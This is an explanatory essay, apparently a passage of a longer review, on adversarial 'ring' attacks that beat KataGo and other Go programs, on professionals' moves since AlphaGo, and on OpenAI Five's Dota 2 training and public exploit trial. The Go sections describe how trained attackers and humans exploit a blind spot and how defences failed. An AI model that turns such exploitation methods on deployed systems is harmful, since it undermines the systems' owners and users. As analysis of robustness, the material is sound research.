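|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits throughout. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the 95 percent interval for the last row is about 58 to 84 percent. The decline from 97 percent is therefore real, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

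Search is a limited defence here because it evaluates positions with the same network that misjudges the ring. It corrects the mistake reliably only if it follows a line to the capture. In ten positions where KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the fully trained attacker set traps that took more moves to close. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

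### Winning without a computer

The attacker had never trained against other programs, but it won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should beat any human. These rates are low, but a player of the attacker's general ability would be expected to win no games.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and played the same strategy by hand. He won 14 of 15 games on the KGS server against its top KataGo bot, which was run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. Shin, a far better player than Pelrine, needed to receive two stones to beat KataGo with conventional play.

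Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, Sai and Golaxy, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists as vulnerable. The attack is a strategy that a person can understand and adapt during a game, and its success against several programs makes it unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network.

### A cycle between a beginner, a champion and an attacker

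An author who was a Go novice played the ring attacker and beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the attacker beats KataGo, amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats amateurs. (In its games with people the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, which must have hurt it somewhat. The team doubts that better predictions would have made much difference.)

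A single Elo rating can't describe this attacker's strength. It scored 97.3 percent against KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 points and would put its rating above 5100. A player with that rating would almost certainly beat any human, but the attacker's games against people imply a rating thousands of points lower.

The cycle is also an exception to the spinning-top picture, in which cycles should matter less among very strong players. A large rating gap is still a good predictor of who will win when all the players are trying to play well in general, but the higher-rated player can still lose to someone who has prepared specifically for that opponent.

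Average-case strength is how well a player does against the opponents it usually meets, and ratings estimate this. Worst-case strength is how well it does against whichever opponent is best at beating it. If $W(\sigma, \pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent $\sigma$ wins against a player $\pi$, with each taking Black half the time, then the exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\sigma} W(\sigma,\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

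A perfect player would score zero, and one that some opponent could always beat would score 0.5. Nobody can check every possible opponent, so a trained attacker's win rate gives only a minimum for the score. The attacker won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's score is at least 0.47. That is close to the worst possible score, even though KataGo is close to the best known player by the other measure. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also found weaknesses in a leading program for video-game football by searching for them systematically, so Go may not be an unusual case.

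KataGo reached a superhuman rating without learning to judge the safety of chains that form a ring, which weakens the inference from a high rating to understanding. A beginner who knows that a chain dies when it runs out of liberties can apply that rule to a ring. Understanding can come in degrees, and KataGo clearly judges ordinary fights better than people do, so this failure doesn't show that it understands nothing about Go. But its rating did not reveal the weakness. People had used and studied the program for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

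### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network making just 32 visits a move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 percent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each one:

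| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
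| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for longer than the December one, yet it lost more often. The two networks faced different attackers, and the later attacker may have been better, so this doesn't show that the extra training made the network more vulnerable. Training each attacker took less than 15 percent of the computing power used to train its target.

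The "gift" attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position and doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. He suspects the rule matters so rarely that the network has learned to ignore it. More search fixes this error fairly easily.

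In the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The defended network learned to beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At equal search, the original network won 66 percent of its games against the defended one, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

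The third defence tested a theory about the cause. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that it builds up its picture of the board from small local patterns, and a ring is too large to recognise locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program using a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly top-human strength. The original ring attacker won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits without any retraining, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. The authors now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots. (AlphaStar's developers had tried to avoid this by training "exploiter" agents to attack their main ones.)

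### KataGo since 2024

These results are for networks that KataGo has since replaced. KataGo's training site announced a larger and stronger series in May 2024, and the program moved to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but that claim is about ordinary analysis. There appears to be no published attack on either the larger networks or the new transformers. The results for the earlier transformer suggest that changing the architecture would not be enough by itself to prevent such attacks.

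In August 2026 Ke Jie, a professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), also quotes him as saying he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick. Outsiders can't test this on AlphaGo, but a separate team that included DeepMind researchers trained an attacker that won 65 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero at 800 visits. That result makes Ke's claim plausible for the older programs, but it doesn't test the 2026 networks.

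### People have blind spots too

One objection to drawing conclusions about understanding is that people also misjudge positions. KataGo's developer points out that some races to capture are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. The test also favored the attacker, which could query its opponent's network at any time and played about a million training games against it, while the opponent could not learn from its losses. If someone could do the same to a frozen copy of Shin Jin-seo, they would quite possibly find a way to beat him regularly. Nobody has tested a human champion this way, so the experiments don't establish that KataGo is more exploitable than one.

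But the access mattered mainly for finding the weakness. Pelrine learned the attack from game records alone and used it on a bot whose network he could not consult. A program open to the public is in much the same position as the frozen copy, since many people can play it repeatedly and share what works, as they did in OpenAI Five's public trial.

The type of mistake KataGo makes is a better answer to the objection. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over a game for a few moves and, without hindsight, reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur can defend against the ring attack almost every time, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring dies. When a professional misreads a difficult race, an amateur usually can't fix the mistake.

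People also seem to learn a more general defense. A novice needs only a short explanation to defend against rings of any size, while KataGo trained on ring positions for well over a year and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape. The comparison is somewhat unfair because KataGo received examples but no explanation. Researchers could make it fair by showing novices ring positions without comment and then testing them on new shapes.

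## Professional Go moves before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been able to study with superhuman programs since 2017. DeepMind had described AlphaGo in a paper without releasing it, so the first publicly available program stronger than the top professionals was a February 2017 update of Leela. Leela Zero followed a few months later. Tournament rules ban these programs during play, so game records show the moves people chose on their own, before and after the programs became available. Professional moves have clearly improved, as rated by the programs. It is harder to tell whether players now judge positions better or reproduce moves they learned from the programs.

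### Scoring a person's move

A program that estimates win probabilities can score anyone's moves. It estimates the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move the program would have chosen. The score is how much lower the first estimate is than the second.

As an invented example, suppose that early in a game Black would have a 52 percent chance of winning after the program's top-rated move, but has a 48 percent chance after the move Black plays. Black's move is 4 percentage points worse. If ten of Black's first 15 moves match the program's top-rated move and the other five are worse by 4, 9, 3, 8 and 6 points, the losses total 30 points, an average of 2 points a move.

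The program estimates each player's chance of winning if it played both sides for the rest of the game. When KataGo gives Black a 70 percent chance, a professional playing Black against another professional may have a smaller advantage, because keeping the lead could depend on moves that only KataGo would find. How much a mistake lowers the win probability also depends on the score. A ten-point mistake can lose an even game, but it barely lowers the win probability of a player who is fifty points ahead.

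Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, reports an average loss of 3.5 points. A later study of professionals' opening moves found an average loss of 2.47 points before Leela's release. The difference could come from the players, the stage of the game or the program that did the scoring.

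### Seventy-one years of decisions

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each move, or 58 billion in all. Their Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the points the move loses, so the 4-point mistake above would score 96.

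Move quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. In Boxmining's *AI Beats World’s Best Go Players*, the yearly median, measured as a difference from a baseline year, stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015 and was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The analysis allows for differences between individual players, so a new generation of stronger professionals can't easily explain the rise. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) had already reported that players' decisions improved after AlphaGo.

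Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their archive, and subtracted its number from 60. Earlier new moves therefore score higher, and a game whose first new move was move 10 would score 50. This index should fall over time because new sequences become harder to find as the archive grows. It did fall for decades, but jumped after the superhuman programs arrived.

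The title of the paper suggests that novelty caused the improvement. The regression results give a more limited picture. This table shows average quality in percentage points, compared with an ordinary move before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the others, but they started further behind and remained slightly worse. They are also rare. If each game contributes one novel move and 59 others, the novel moves directly account for only about 3 percent of the total improvement. They might have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handle better, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI improved decisions by increasing novelty.

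### Who improved, and where in the game

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2025) looked more closely at the years around Leela's release. It used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players.

Before the release, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Over a player's 15 moves, that adds up to 37 points, which would reduce an even chance of winning to 13 percent against an opponent who lost nothing. Real opponents lost about as much, so the games stayed close. After the release, the average loss per move fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent.

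The improvement was gradual. Allowing for trends, Choi and colleagues found that quality had been rising by 0.007 points a quarter before the release and rose by a further 0.116 points a quarter afterwards. They estimated a gain of about 0.2 points in the first full quarter and 1.3 by the end of 2019. That pattern fits people studying with a new tool better than a single shock from watching AlphaGo win.

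Large mistakes became rarer too. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's win probability fell by at least 10 percentage points from that player's previous move. Errors decreased by 34 percent, from roughly 16 to 11 per hundred players' openings. The largest single drop in win probability in an opening shrank by 22 percent.

Players under 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points a move more than older players, depending on the statistical controls. Most of this extra gain came early in the game, with an average of 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. These figures imply an average of about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that the opening offers the most room to learn because so many moves are possible and players had relied on convention.

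The researchers had no data on who used the programs or how much, so they also compared countries. On Google's scale of search interest in AlphaGo, China scored 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. Chinese and Korean players improved significantly more than Japanese players. Gains varied little with skill, reaching up to 45 percent for the top tenth of players and 49 percent for those at the bottom.

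Younger players' win rate against older players also rose, from 53.1 percent in 2015–2016 to 58.5 percent in 2017–2019. With controls for rank and other factors, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that. The rest could reflect better play later in the game, or age, since the young players were approaching their best years while some of the older ones were declining.

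### A measure of tension

These studies judge moves by how much they worsen the player's position. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) examines what kinds of positions people play, focusing on tension, or how much unsettled parts of the board depend on one another.

Their measure uses KataGo's forecast of who will own each point at the end, which runs from −1 (certainly White) to +1 (certainly Black). They divide a position into chains of stones and patches of empty points whose ownership is in doubt. They then add a stone at a random empty point, have KataGo forecast again, and record how far the forecast shifts around each chain or patch. After five such trials, they calculate the strength of the link between two of these units, $i$ and $j$:

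$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\left|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\right|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the shift around unit $i$, and the bar means an average over the trials. A link is strong when the two forecasts tend to move together, or consistently in opposite directions. The first factor weakens links between distant units, with a range $L_0$ that shrinks as the board fills. The last factor gives more weight to chains that are short of liberties when they face other chains, and to large patches of disputed territory.

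The tension of the whole position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many units depend strongly on one another. If four chains form two separate pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair, the eigenvalue is 1. It rises to 3 if every chain has a link of strength 1 to each of the other three, in which case a move anywhere could affect everything else.

Cerioli and colleagues measured tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until it began to rise around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Since 2016, tension in professional games has been close to that in games Leela Zero plays against itself, though the Leela Zero games have slightly more in the middle of the game.

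High tension doesn't by itself indicate skill. Random play produces more tension than professional play, and so does beginners' play, because beginners fight in close contact and leave many weak groups. Among amateurs, tension falls steadily as rank improves. Cerioli and colleagues infer that the rise among professionals must be a change of style, since ordinary improvement would have lowered tension. The inference is reasonable, although the amateur trend may not continue at the professional level.

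They attribute the early part of the rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006, but something else may have started the trend. The programs of that time were much weaker than professionals, so I would expect their influence to be small. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement in move quality after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone.

The study also compares mistakes, defined as moves that lose at least three points on the board by KataGo's reckoning. The computer games come from open tournaments between programs of very different strengths:

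| | All positions | Close positions only |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals since 2016 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Tournament programs | 21.0% | 2.1% |

The first column makes the programs look four times as careless as people because it includes moves played after one side is far ahead. Programs that ignore the margin of victory, as AlphaGo did, give up points once they are far ahead, and those that are far behind often play on with hopeless invasions where a professional would resign. The second column leaves out everything after a player's chance of winning first goes above 90 percent or below 10 percent, and there people look more careless than the programs. This comparison is weaker late in the game, because the computer games usually stop being close much earlier than the human ones.

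Professionals made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves. Their error rate reached 5 to 10 percent in the middle of the game and nearly 15 percent around moves 170 to 190, where fatigue and shortage of time may contribute. The paper's data show that players now enter more complicated positions. But it gives no comparable error rates for professionals before 2016, so the data can't show that players have become better at handling such positions, which is the claim in the title.

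### Did the programs cause the improvement?

Much else changed in Go over these decades. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) tracks the first two moves of 118,348 games dating back to 1600 and links changes in opening fashion to wars, new rules, international tournaments and the internet. From the early 1990s, online servers let players all over the world practise together, and large digital archives made games easier to study. Some changes that look like effects of AI began earlier. The variety of first moves reached a low point in 2012, then rose moderately when the AI programs arrived.

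There is a strong case, though, that the programs improved move quality. The internet, the archives and the growth of professional Go all came during the long period in which Shin and colleagues found little improvement. Move quality then rose when superhuman programs became available, and it rose more in the groups likely to have used them more. Neither comparison has a clean control group, because Japan differs from China and South Korea in other ways and older players also had access to the programs. If older players also learned from the programs, comparing them with younger players will underestimate the total effect.

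Chess offers a better natural experiment because players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had to wait until 1989. Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, argues that the computers helped by substituting for scarce human training partners. In that work, only players weaker than the computers improved when they gained access. Go professionals of every level improved, which makes sense if the programs were stronger than all of them.

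### Memory or judgement

Players memorised a good deal. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard corner patterns that professionals play early in the game, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of the total. After Leela's release their share rose to 37 percent, and a pattern that almost nobody had played before reached 18.7 percent. A standard index of concentration rose from 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20, and the best players converged the most.

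This is compatible with the rise in novelty because the two studies measure different things. The novelty index compares a game with past games, while concentration compares it with other games from the same year. If everyone adopts the same new corner pattern, play can become both newer and more uniform. The same pattern can also appear in many different positions, depending on what is in the other three corners.

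Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether memorisation could explain their results:

- About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60 percent improved as well.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had left all earlier records, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players chose better replies just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred sequence.
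- Adding 600,000 moves from simulated AI games to the archive, as if they had come before AlphaGo, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

Together these results rule out the simplest form of the memorisation explanation, in which players repeat a program's games move by move. They are weaker evidence against partial memorisation. A new position can still contain a familiar corner, so a player could use a memorised pattern at move 30. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or Leela Zero's first. The programs also show good replies to inferior moves, and Shin Jin-seo has described using them to predict what opponents will play.

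Extra thinking time is another possible explanation for the improvement in later moves. *The dual edges of AI* reports that players now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the stages that follow. Memorising the opening could therefore improve decisions at move 40 just by leaving more time for them. Shin and colleagues' tests don't separate this effect from better judgement, but researchers with clock records could do so by comparing moves on which players spent equal time.

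The division between memory and judgement may be too sharp. A commenter on the website of Karlsson, a writer who discussed the Go research, found it very helpful to test sequences with a program and see why they failed, but thought the learning might still be mostly pattern recognition, trained on many examples. That would count as better judgement if the patterns worked in positions the player had never studied. KataGo's policy network also learns from examples, and few people would say that it only memorises them.

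Most likely, professionals imitate the programs heavily in the opening and have also learned something more general that helps them for perhaps another 20 or 30 moves. There is little evidence that their judgement has improved in the rest of the game. Professionals still train by copying the programs' moves as closely as they can, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a summary of reporting from Seoul in 2026.

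### Scoring people by the program they study

All the quality scores are partly circular. Choi and colleagues graded professionals with Leela Zero, a program that many of those players had studied. A player who copied the kinds of moves it rates highly would score better even if some of those choices made no difference to the result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has noted a similar change among backgammon players in the 1990s, and Boxmining reports his view that people who train with machines naturally make more moves that machines rate highly.

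Scoring the moves with a different program helps only a little. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, but it learned through self-play much as Leela Zero did and may favor the same moves. The ring attacks on several programs suggest that the two may also make the same mistakes, though the positions in those attacks are too rare in professional games to affect the averages much.

A better defence of the method is that the programs beat every professional on even terms, so their evaluations are good evidence about which moves win, at least when the difference is large. The 34 percent fall in errors of 10 points or more is therefore more convincing than the average gain of 0.756 points, some of which may come from choosing between moves that are equally good when humans play them.

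Game results can't show whether professionals have improved since AlphaGo, because professionals mostly play one another. If all of them improved equally, their win rates and ratings would stay the same. A fixed opponent would avoid this problem, but no one can now arrange for the professionals of 2015 to play a 2026 program. Late endgames might allow a comparison, because the best move can sometimes be worked out exactly. Researchers could then score professionals from before and after AlphaGo against the correct answer instead of a program's evaluation, though they would have to match the positions for difficulty and allow for time pressure.

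## OpenAI Five at Dota 2

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a real-time game with hidden information and five players a side, without the tree search that gave AlphaGo much of its strength. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Two games are too few to show how much stronger it was than OG. The 7,257 competitive games it played against the public later that month, and matches between different versions of the program, are better evidence of its strength.

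### Five copies of one network

Berner and colleagues trained a single neural network with 159 million weights and ran five copies of it, one for each hero. Each copy receives nearly the same 16,000 numbers describing the game, plus an input that identifies the hero to control. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, so its choices can depend on something no longer in view, such as an enemy hero who has walked into the fog of war.

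OpenAI Five's teamwork differs from a human team's because its copies share a policy and see almost the same things, while human players have to guess or ask what their teammates intend. OpenAI (2018) quotes the commentator Blitz, a former professional, who said an early version felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". This selflessness came partly from a setting OpenAI chose for training.

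The network started with random weights and learned from self-play. It played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones. OpenAI included the older versions because strategies can form cycles, so a program that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat a strategy it could beat months earlier. By the match with OG, the network had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019).

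### A reward written by hand

AlphaGo Zero's only reward was the result of the game. In Dota 2 the result comes only after thousands of decisions, so the OpenAI team wrote a more detailed reward based on their knowledge of the game. Each hero got 5 points when its side won, 6 when its side destroyed one of the enemy's barracks, and between 2.25 and 4.5 for a tower. A hero also got 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained and lost a point for dying.

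Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on, so late events would dominate the training if they kept their full value. The training therefore multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 every ten minutes. A barracks that falls after half an hour is worth 6 × 0.6³, or 1.3 points, while the win is still worth 5. The training also subtracts the other team's average reward, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

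A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, controls how much the heroes share. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With $\tau$ at 0.3, that hero receives 3.8 points and each of the others 0.3. With $\tau$ at 1, all five receive 1 point. OpenAI started with a low $\tau$, because heroes learn basic skills faster when the reward depends on their own actions, and raised it to 1 during training.

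Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The agent learned much more slowly, but it still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently. The detailed reward may therefore have mainly sped up learning rather than made it possible, though the experiment stopped far below professional strength. People still gave OpenAI Five a good deal of guidance about what matters in Dota 2, even though it did not learn by imitating human games.

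### How far ahead the training looks

Destroying a tower may help a team win only ten minutes later. Reinforcement learning usually discounts such delayed rewards, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues turn this number into a time, the horizon:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. If $\gamma$ is 0.99926, $H$ is 0.133/0.00074, or 180 seconds. A reward 180 seconds away has about 37 percent of its full weight, and one five minutes away has 19 percent. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99981 extends the horizon to 12 minutes and gives a reward five minutes away 66 percent of its full weight.

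OpenAI continued training a skilled agent, originally trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, at several horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons beat the original more often, with diminishing gains up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. In the main training run, it raised the horizon from one minute to 14.

The experiment shows that the training could connect actions with consequences several minutes later, but not that the program plans ahead during a game. A policy can learn that attacking a tower usually helps without representing what will happen afterwards, much as a person can have a good habit without remembering the reason for it.

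Berner and colleagues looked for plans more directly by training small extra outputs to predict, from the network's memory, whether each hero would soon help destroy a given building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then dropped to zero when OG's players chased them away. The memory evidently contained information about the next minute or two. But a spectator could have made the same predictions from the heroes' positions, so the predictions could reflect a good reading of the situation rather than an intention to take the tower.

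### A smaller version of the game

OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items the heroes bought, which ones they kept at hand, and the order in which they improved their abilities. The rules also controlled the courier, a unit that delivers purchases.

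Before a game, teams normally take turns choosing heroes, and experts consider this "draft" very difficult. The limit on heroes let a computer handle it by enumeration. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could have the network estimate the chance of winning for every pair in advance. A simple search then picked the best hero at each turn. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairs, far too many for this method.

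It is unclear whether the program could have learned the full game. In a test of early training, using 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed learning by only about 20 percent. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training the main program with up to 25 heroes, it played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players, and OpenAI went back to the smaller set. The second result is more relevant to professional play because it comes from a program that was already strong.

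The program also received game data directly instead of reading pixels from a screen. Berner and colleagues say people could get all of this information too, but only by clicking around the map and menus, while OpenAI Five received all of it at every step. They don't think this biased the comparison much.

OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, with a range of 167 to 267. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in laboratory tests, and probably longer in a real game. OpenAI Five's reaction time stayed the same however much was happening on the screen. An earlier version had reacted in 80 milliseconds. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher who commented on the match with OG, thought the final version looked like a player with very good but not impossible mechanical skills.

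### From a one-on-one bot to the champions

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program, in 2017, played the game one-on-one. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results against professionals, including 10–0 against Arteezy and 2–0 on stage against Dendi, a former world champion. Sumail, a top one-on-one player, lost all six of his games against the program and called it unbeatable, though he won two of three against the previous day's version.

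OpenAI then let people at the tournament play over 1,000 games against the bot, using any tricks they liked. The players found three ways to win. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase until dozens were following the player around the map, and the bot's undefended tower eventually fell. This weakness had not appeared in any of the professionals' games.

The five-player program had a mixed record in 2018 and a perfect one afterwards:

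| Date | Opponent | Conditions | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | four former professionals and a fifth expert | a courier for every hero; the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes in game 3 | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | private; a courier for every hero | 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | one courier per team; a third party chose the heroes | 0–2 |
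| October 2018 | Team Lithium | private | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | private | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | private | 3–0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | public; the teams drafted | 2–0 |

The August 5 match shows how much the choice of heroes matters. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent after the first draft and 76 percent after the second, and it won both games. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad team of heroes. It estimated its chance at 2.9 percent before the game began, and it lost to the same five people.

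Later in August, OpenAI replaced the extra couriers with the usual single one. The extra couriers had kept bringing healing items to the front, which let the heroes attack almost without pause. OpenAI Five had trained with one courier for only six days when it lost both its games at The International, the world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the defeats to too little training, remaining bugs and the scripted parts, not to the courier change. Since several conditions changed at once and the opponents were better, two games aren't enough to determine which of these mattered most.

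OpenAI Five returned in 2019 with eight times as much training. OG chose an unorthodox line-up to target its weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 53 to 65 percent after OG chose its first hero. That estimate assumes that both sides will play as OpenAI Five does, but Berner and colleagues mention that people play Riki, one of OG's heroes, very differently.

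OpenAI Five won the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. If the two teams were equally strong, OpenAI Five would still win 2–0 one time in four, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its true win rate against OG goes as low as 16 percent. OG had also declined since winning its title, and Irpan notes that one ranking placed it 11th in the world at the time.

The private matches are better evidence. OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams from October 2018 onwards, which would put the lower end of the confidence interval for its win rate at 74 percent if the games were comparable. They were not fully comparable, because the program kept changing and some games used preset heroes or gave both teams the same ones. But these hero rules also make it unlikely that the program's drafting method explains the whole record.

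After the match, OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview quoted by Irpan that his team would certainly win one game out of five. He thought that over 50 games, a series that was never played, they would start to win "very very reliably".

### Four days against the public

From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five, mainly to find out whether people could exploit it. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 percent. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them right after the draft. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

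The true win rate probably lies between these two figures. Counting every abandoned game as a win overstates it, because some people left for technical or personal reasons. Leaving out all the abandoned games probably understates it, because most people seem to have quit when they were losing. The difference doesn't matter much. A bigger problem is that any such average depends on who played. The 3,193 teams played just over two games each, and most were far below professional strength.

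OpenAI Five's losses are more informative than its wins. Only 29 teams beat it, and the first victory came after 459 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* puts the average rating of the winning players at 6,500 MMR, above the 5,500 that OpenAI had earlier placed at the 99th percentile. These teams won 24 percent of their games, but that figure overstates their strength because it includes only teams that won at least once.

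One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human victories. A team with an even chance in each game would do that once in 1,024 attempts, and a team with a 1 percent chance would essentially never do it, so this team had almost certainly found an effective strategy. *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* says the team used split-pushing, in which players spread out and attack buildings in different places instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. Berner and colleagues describe the program as relying heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing would make sense against it.

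The team could repeat its strategy because OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the trial, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains. A human team that had lost three games to split-pushing would probably have changed its approach by the fourth.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet takes the trial as evidence against OpenAI Five. He calls the program "very brittle" because non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days, and adds that it didn't even generalise to the whole of Dota 2. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness without finding any "easy-to-execute exploits" of the kind that defeat hand-written bots.

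Brockman's narrower claim fits the numbers better. Three teams beat the program in the first 1,000 games and 26 more in the remaining 6,257, only a slightly higher rate. If someone had found a trick that ordinary players could copy, wins against the program should have become much more common by the last day. By comparison, a program of beginner strength could beat KataGo almost every time with the ring attack. Beating OpenAI Five seems to have required both a good plan and very strong players.

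But Chollet is right that a 99 percent average does not establish robustness. If the ten-win team's true win rate was around 70 percent, the program's exploitability was at least 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is the worst possible score. The reports don't give the team's full record, though, and a winning streak picked out of a longer record would overstate its strength. The trial also lasted only four days, and OpenAI shut the program down on April 22, whereas KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years.

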